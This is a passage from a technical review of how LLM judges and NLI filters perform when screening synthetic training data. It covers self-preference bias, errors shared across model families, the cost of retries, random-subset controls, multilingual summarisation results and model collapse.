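*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) comes closest to testing filters. Its judges gave yes/no verdicts on requirements that a program could check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. The paper's measure of self-preference is a judge's false-accept rate on its own output divided by its rate on unrelated models' output, so 1 means no self-preference. For code, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5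 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time overall, so its false-accept rate on other models' code may have been tiny, and its rate on its own code could still be modest. GPT-5's own failing code was also for harder problems, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in comparisons of code of similar difficulty.

For simple writing instructions, most ratios were between 1 and 1.5, and only two of the 12 were clearly above 1. Checking claims against short sources is probably closer to this task than to predicting whether code will pass a test. Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two texts than when they assessed a single text, which is another reason for filters to judge claims one at a time.

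Newer models still rank their own text highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions and rank all eight answers to each. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 positions. But a high rank doesn't guarantee that a text passes a threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, presumably because it scores strictly in general. The study has no completed review by physicians, so it can't show which judges were right.

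A judge's preference for its own text can extend to text from other models in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four older open families on pairs of answers that none of the judges had written. Qwen's answers received 62% of the support from the Qwen judge and 54% from the others. Across the four families, this advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and controlling for human judgments of quality didn't reduce it. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it per token, and this predictability statistically accounted for 61% of the effect. Pombal and colleagues, by contrast, found only a weak link between preference and predictability.

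*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference in ten judges after controlling for quality, though the judges varied a lot. Overall, self-preference exists but is often small and depends on the judge and the task.

Several of these studies use other models to establish quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for example, measures self-preference against the verdicts of three "gold" judges. This method would miss any mistake that the gold judges share with the judge under test.

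### Different models, same mistakes

Such shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Even unrelated models should exceed 33%, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but a shared mistake weakens a filter whatever its cause.

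Models from the same company agreed on slightly more of their errors. Two accurate models also tended to share more errors, even if they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. This made less accurate models look better than they were, because the judge accepted every wrong answer that matched its own.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with judges that used their own knowledge to mark written answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy.

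Models from different companies also share errors when judging entailment, a task closer to claim filtering. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different companies, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9. By the same measure, ten human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, so people seem to make more varied mistakes.

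### The effect of retries

Retries give a filter more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose every candidate for a source is bad and the filter wrongly passes 10% of such claims. The probability that at least one of six independent attempts gets through is

1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47.

If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of six bad claims passes would be 11% with a false-accept rate of 2%, 47% with 10%, and 88% with 30%. Real attempts are not fully independent. If the filter always passed bad claims from one source in ten and never passed any from the others, six attempts per source would let through bad claims from no more than one source in ten. With an average false-accept rate of 10%, 47% is therefore the worst case.

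Most datasets mix easy and hard sources. Suppose 70% of the generated claims are good for 90% of sources, and none are good for the other 10%. The filter passes 90% of good claims and 10% of bad ones. For each source, the program stops at the first claim that passes, or after six attempts.

| Attempt that passed | Share of kept claims | Bad claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 64% | 6% |
| 2nd | 22% | 9% |
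| 3rd | 8% | 15% |
| 4th | 3% | 27% |
| 5th | 2% | 48% |
| 6th | 1% | 70% |

Most claims that pass on the sixth attempt are bad, even though the filter's error rates never change. By then, nearly all the easy sources have produced an accepted claim, so most of the remaining sources are hopeless. Allowing six attempts instead of one raises the share of sources with a claim from 60% to 95%, but it also raises the share of bad claims from 6.1% to 9.3%. Stopping after two attempts seems a better tradeoff, since it would cover 81% of sources with 6.8% bad claims.

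Human checks of generated maths solutions support this reasoning. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that wrongly accepted answers were more common on problems that had needed more attempts, and that LLM judges underestimated how common these errors were. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues that any filter with false accepts limits the accuracy that retries can reach, however many are made. In the example above, unlimited attempts would leave 14% of the kept claims bad.

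Developers should therefore record which attempt produced each claim and set a low limit on attempts. Rewriting a rejected claim in response to the judge's feedback adds another risk, because the rewrite may fix only the fault that the judge detected.

### Safeguards and their costs

Hiding the generator's name from the judge is easy but does little to stop the judge favouring its own answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges favoured their own answers by 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown.

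Using a judge from a different model family than the generator removes direct self-preference, which is why Theologitis and colleagues kept OpenAI's models off the panel that checked GPT-5's claims. However, the best available judge may be from the excluded family. Pombal and colleagues found that a five-family panel reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that the quality of its members mattered more than their diversity. Because different families share many errors, replacing a strong judge with a much weaker one just to change families would be a mistake.

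Adding an NLI model alongside the judge is a bigger change, because it is a different kind of model and was trained on different labels. It takes little compute to run, but it rejects some good claims, with little benefit in return if it accepts the same bad claims as the judge. Adding one made sense for Chung and colleagues, because their generator had graded its own claims.

Including the source in the filter's input makes the filter less dependent on what it learned in training, where similar models are most likely to share mistakes. Each check takes more compute as the source gets longer. The filter can also still be biased, since some of Pombal and colleagues' judges favoured their own output even when everything they needed was in the text.

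Developers run a held-out second filter only on samples of the finished data, and don't use it to select claims, tune prompts or decide when to retry. If the first filter's scores rise from one version of the pipeline to the next and the held-out filter's scores don't, the pipeline is probably exploiting the first filter's mistakes. BLEURT served this purpose for Deutsch and colleagues when it rated the optimised translations as average. Developers can't use the held-out filter to remove the bad claims it finds, because it would then become part of the selection. It can also miss the same errors as the first filter.

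Human audits of accepted claims are the best way to find errors that all the filters share. If a random sample of 300 accepted claims contains no bad ones, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all accepted claims are bad. At the *MiniCheck* annotators' pace, one person could check all 300 in a little over eight hours. Claims that passed only after several attempts are worth sampling separately, because in the example above a random sample of 300 would include only about seven claims accepted on the fifth or sixth attempt.

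## What filtering does to the data and to models trained on it

A filter can raise the average quality of a dataset without improving the models trained on it. It removes errors, but it also leaves fewer examples and changes their mix. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) separates these three effects. All three probably occurred in Chung and colleagues' dataset, where the NLI filter left far fewer claims and a smaller share of refuting ones.

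Filtering can change the mix even among good items. Suppose one good claim in ten is a loose paraphrase of its source, and the filter passes 60% of these but 90% of the other good claims. Loose paraphrases then make up only 6.9% of the good claims in the filtered data (0.06 / 0.87). Purity doesn't reflect this loss, because all good claims count equally toward it.

### Why a test needs a random subset

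Comparing a model trained on filtered data with one trained on all the data measures the three effects together. To separate them, developers need a third model, trained on a random subset the same size as the filtered set. Any difference between this model and the full-data model is due to the amount of data, and any difference between it and the filtered-data model is due to the filter's choices.

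Even with those choices, the filtered set has both fewer errors and a different mix of examples, so either could explain the result. If the random subset has as many examples of each class and language as the filtered set, the balance of classes and languages can't explain the result, but differences in length or wording still can.

### News summaries in 45 languages

The fullest multilingual test that includes a random subset as a control is probably mFACE (Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues, 2022, *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*). Its models are several generations old, but few later studies include such a control. It used XLSum, a set of about 1.1 million BBC articles in 45 languages, with each article's opening sentence serving as its summary. Journalists wrote these sentences, so the test was not on generated text, but the summaries have a similar fault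 because an opening sentence often contains details that the rest of the article doesn't.

The filter was mT5-XXL, a large multilingual model that Aharoni and colleagues fine-tuned on 162,000 English NLI pairs and 37,000 pairs in 15 languages. It had two labels and kept a summary if the probability of entailment was above 0.5. It kept an average of 41% of summaries, ranging from 28% in Punjabi to 69% in Japanese. Because it kept 60% of the English summaries, English grew from about 27% of the training data to 35%.

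Aharoni and colleagues then trained summarisers on all the data, on the filtered data, and on a random subset with as many examples per language as the filtered set. For each model, they chose a checkpoint (a version saved during training) either by ROUGE or by entailment score. The entailment score is the NLI model's rating of whether the article supports the new summary.

| Training data | Checkpoint chosen by | Entailment score | ROUGE-L |
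|---|---|---|---|
| All | ROUGE | 64.4 | 33.7 |
| Random subset | ROUGE | 69.6 | 33.4 |
| Filtered | ROUGE | 72.2 | 34.0 |
| All | Entailment | 67.8 | 33.2 |
| Filtered | Entailment | 76.5 | 33.0 |

When checkpoints were chosen by ROUGE, filtering raised the entailment score by 7.8 points, but discarding the same number of summaries at random raised it by 5.2. About two thirds of the gain therefore didn't depend on which summaries were discarded.

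The most likely reason a random half of the data gave more faithful summaries is that long training on these opening sentences teaches a model to add details of its own. The model trained on all the data reached its best entailment score after 3,600 training steps and its best ROUGE score after 15,000, by which time the entailment score had fallen by more than three points. If the model trained on the random subset reached its best ROUGE score earlier, that would explain its gain.

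The remaining 2.6 points are also doubtful, because the NLI model that chose the training data also graded the results. The filter beat the random subset in 37 of the 45 languages. These were all 13 for which the NLI model had labelled training pairs and 24 of the other 32, so the filter may choose better in languages with labelled pairs. But each model was trained only once, so a small difference in any one language is weak evidence.

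Human ratings avoid the circularity. For each language, three bilingual raters judged 100 summaries from each system. Following Rashkin and colleagues, they asked whether "according to the article" could precede the summary. The table gives the average share of summaries they rated attributable.

| Training data | Checkpoint chosen by ROUGE | Checkpoint chosen by entailment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.47 |
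| Filtered | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| All, with entailment markers | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The best filtered model reached 0.52, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary model, but it also used a different checkpoint. Changing the checkpoint without filtering added 0.03. Filtering added 0.02 with the ordinary model's checkpoint and 0.05 with the other. Nobody rated the summaries from the random-subset model, so some of the gain from filtering may be due to the smaller amount of data.

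The last row of the table shows an alternative to discarding data. Aharoni and colleagues put a marker in front of every article to indicate whether its summary had passed the filter, trained on all the examples, and then put the "entailed" marker in front of each article they wanted summarized. This worked better than filtering with the checkpoint chosen by ROUGE, but not with the other checkpoint. The method is still worth trying for languages with little data, where filtering can leave too few examples. Scottish Gaelic, for example, kept only 557 of its 1,313.

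### How well the mFACE filter matched the raters

The entailment score correlated at only 0.36 with the human ratings of attribution. Aharoni and colleagues also trained a copy of mT5-XXL on most of their 31,499 rated summaries, and its scores correlated at 0.57 with the held-out ratings. The trained scorer had an advantage because it learned from the same raters and the same kind of summary, but the result still suggests that developers who already have thousands of ratings should train a filter on them.

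The raters also judged the BBC's own opening sentences and found only 31% of them attributable. If the training data was similar, the filter, which kept 41%, must have kept many bad summaries. Even if it passed every attributable summary, its purity would be at most 0.76 (0.31 / 0.41, with every language counting equally). The averages hide large differences between languages:

| Language | Training summaries kept by the filter | BBC summaries rated attributable |
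|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 69% | 7% |
| English | 60% | 30% |
| Indonesian | 52% | 14% |
| Bengali | 49% | 61% |
| Marathi | 29% | 52% |

By the raters' standard, at most about one in ten of the Japanese summaries the filter kept was attributable. In Marathi, the filter must have discarded at least 44% of the attributable summaries, because it kept only 29% of all summaries and 52% were attributable. These figures are rough, since each human percentage comes from 100 summaries. The Japanese raters may also have been unusually strict, because they accepted at most 19% of any model's summaries. But differences this large make it unlikely that a threshold of 0.5 was equally strict in every language.

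### Quality scores and usefulness for training

Properties that developers often use to judge generated data, such as its diversity or the share that passes a filter, can be poor guides to how useful the data is for training. In *RoSE*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2026) had six language models generate training texts for three classification tasks in 11 languages. For each of the 33 combinations of task and language, they trained a small classifier on each generator's texts and tested it on human-labelled data to find the best generator. They then checked which simpler measures would have picked the same generator.

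One of these measures was a filter's yield, the share of texts that survived a revision step in which the generator checked its own output. Choosing by yield identified the best generator in seven of the 33 cases, compared with five for random choice. Averaged over the languages, generators chosen by yield scored 4.7 F1 points below the best generator, and those chosen at random scored 4.6 points below it. Measures of vocabulary and diversity did little better.

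Cegin and colleagues had more success with a method that trains a classifier on one generator's texts and tests it on all the others' texts. It found the best generator in 20 cases and lost an average of only 0.76 points. But it depends on ten human examples per label in the generation prompts, and without them three simpler measures did better.

This study shows that a high yield is weak evidence of useful data. It compares whole generators and doesn't test scores from NLI models or LLM judges, so it can't show that those scores are equally uninformative. In their survey of generated data, Zhang and colleagues want evaluation to shift from performance on downstream tasks to properties of the data itself, but Cegin and colleagues' results are a good reason to keep testing both.

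Downstream tests can also mislead if the two datasets differ in more than the filter. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, the German law project, compares two ways of generating questions and answers. The simple pipeline uses one prompt and no filter. The other asks for questions at four levels of difficulty, from the meaning of a clause to cases that involve several sections of the law, and then has a reviewer model discard bad pairs. These are the shares of correct answers to open questions on the German Civil Code:

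| Model | Before training | Simple pipeline | Graded and filtered pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 37.6% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.8% | 46.6% | 76.4% |

The gains are large, but how much the filter contributed is unknown. The team left the simple pipeline unfiltered because a filter would "blur the baseline comparison", yet filtering only one of the two pipelines blurs it more. Training on all 31,777 graded pairs, and on a random 23,905 of them, would have isolated the filter's effect. The range of questions probably mattered more, since the filter removed only a quarter of the pairs, mostly at the two easier levels, where many were near-duplicates.

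Comparisons of filtered with unfiltered data are similarly limited, because without a random subset as a control, they can't show whether a gain came from which examples were kept. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that filtering affected the trained model less than the generator's size did. In a comparison in *CuratorKIT* (2026), using two filters together raised the trained model's faithfulness score by at most 0.007.

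*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes training Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each selected in one of three ways: by DeepSeek-V3, by a small classifier that reads the internal states of Qwen3-1.7B, or at random. Both filters generally beat random selection, although the random set sometimes caught up at medium set sizes. A filter's choices can therefore help, and a small model can filter about as well as a much larger one.

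### Good items that filters discard

A filter is especially likely to wrongly reject hard items if it resembles the generator or relies on how probable a text is. Sheen and Zhou show in a simple statistical model that this can happen even when the filter measures errors exactly. If the generator's answers vary little, the ones that pass are mostly for questions it could already answer well, so training on them improves it little.

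In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) filtered generated images of handwritten digits, keeping the 10% that a second model rated most realistic. They applied this limit to each digit separately because the digits that are easy to generate would otherwise have filled the dataset. Even then, the filter rejected too many of the less common ways of writing a digit.

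Filters don't always favour easy items. The reviewer in the German law project rejected a quarter of the pairs overall but kept all 441 questions that combine several sections. The team thinks this suggests that the reviewer removes noise and keeps rare items. But these questions offer the most opportunities for error, so the reviewer may instead have accepted flawed ones. Reading a few dozen of them would help settle this.

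Dialect and informal spelling probably cause false rejects too, because most NLI training data is in standard language. Developers can measure this by having a speaker rewrite 100 supported claims in a dialect without changing their meaning. If fewer of the rewritten claims pass, the filter is penalising the wording. The same test with loose paraphrases, rare names and unusual number formats would show which other kinds of good claims are likely to be rejected. Developers could then lower the threshold for those kinds of claims or have people check the rejected items.

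### Imperfect filters and model collapse

Losses like these can accumulate when developers train a model on generated data, use it to generate more, and repeat. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. In the earlier example, loose paraphrases fell from 10% of the good claims to 6.9% in one round. If each new model reproduced the mix it was trained on, they would fall to 1.4% after five rounds. Errors can also build up from round to round, which a filter is supposed to prevent.

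Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the filter must be in an idealised case with two labels and unlimited data. Let *s* again be the share of good items that pass and *f* the share of bad ones. The trained model reaches perfect accuracy if

share of bad items before filtering < 1 / (1 + f/s)

and learns exactly the wrong labels if the share is higher. For the LLM judge that passes 90% of good claims and 30% of bad ones, the limit is 75%. The formula is equivalent to requiring a purity above one half, so the kept labels only have to be right more often than wrong.

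Feng and colleagues' conclusion is far too optimistic as a rule for real datasets. Yi and colleagues object that it is based on random label noise, whereas a generator's errors depend on what it has and hasn't learned. If a generator always misreads the same kind of sentence and the filter passes the mistakes, more data doesn't cancel them out.

Feng and colleagues also tested the idea with a small model that predicted the eigenvalues of matrices. The model got about 20% of them right to within 1%. A new model trained on ten million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the original, while a perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model began to beat the original when the filter passed every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. Only about a third of the kept answers were right at that point, so the condition from the theory was stricter than necessary. Wrong answers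 can differ from each other in this task, which probably makes them less harmful than wrong labels in a task with only two labels.

A second experiment used the English part of XLSum. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on an eighth of the articles, had it summarise all of them, and trained new models on selected summaries. They compared four ways of selecting:

- The summaries most similar to the human ones gave the best results. An eighth of the generated summaries, chosen this way, beat the entire human-written training set.
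- The summaries that Llama-2 itself considered most probable gave a better model than the original.
- The summaries that a fine-tuned Llama-3 considered most probable were about as useful as a random selection, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries.
- Random selection at best roughly matched the original model.

A stronger model is therefore not always a better filter. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 picked examples that were easy to learn from, and its success also depended on having articles it hadn't been trained on. But they measured success by word overlap with the BBC's opening sentences, and Aharoni and colleagues' raters found only 30% of the English opening sentences attributable to the article. A model can match those sentences more closely by adding details the article doesn't contain, so the experiment can't show whether any of these filters improved faithfulness.

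The filter's own errors matter more over many rounds. Yi and colleagues prove for a linear model that filtering reduces random error but biases the model towards what the filter accepts as correct. One round helps if the reduction in random error outweighs the bias. With repeated rounds and growing amounts of data, the model converges to that standard, and the influence of the original human data fades. A stricter filter speeds up this convergence but doesn't change the end point.

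In the digit experiment, which followed this pattern, Yi and colleagues started with a generator trained on 500 real images and retrained it 40 times on filtered output. With a strong filter, the images improved quickly, then levelled off at an error score (FID) of 21.2, still worse than the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker filters, the improvement stopped early or reversed. In a test on news summaries, the gains from filtering levelled off within 15 rounds, but that filter compared each summary with a human one, so the result doesn't apply to reference-free filters.

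A filter can cause model collapse that wouldn't have happened without it. Training on all the data from earlier rounds, including the original human data, normally keeps a model's output varied. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that this protection fails if each round keeps only the items closest to a fixed ideal. The variety then shrinks towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly. They are mainly concerned with institutions such as hospitals, which check generated data against their own narrow records and so discard cases that are common elsewhere. Building a shared standard from several institutions' data, without exchanging the records, reduced the loss of variety.

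Support checks should be less prone to this, because a source supports many different claims and a good filter passes them all. Keeping only the highest-scoring claims is riskier, since it favors claims close to the kind the judge scores highest. Strict thresholds can also do harm by leaving too little data. In Sheen and Zhou's model, when training updates only some of the trained model's parameters, as in many fine-tuning methods that use little compute, tightening the threshold first reduces the error and then increases it.

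Many fact-checking datasets go through only one round of generation, so the long-run results matter less for them than the filter's immediate biases. Developers who have some trusted data can use it to check for those biases during training. FROST, the method in *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026), uses real training examples to estimate whether each generated item will help the model, and selects items on that basis. It needs no separate filter model. In an advertising system, adding all the generated data made the model worse than training on real data alone, but adding only the items FROST selected made it better.
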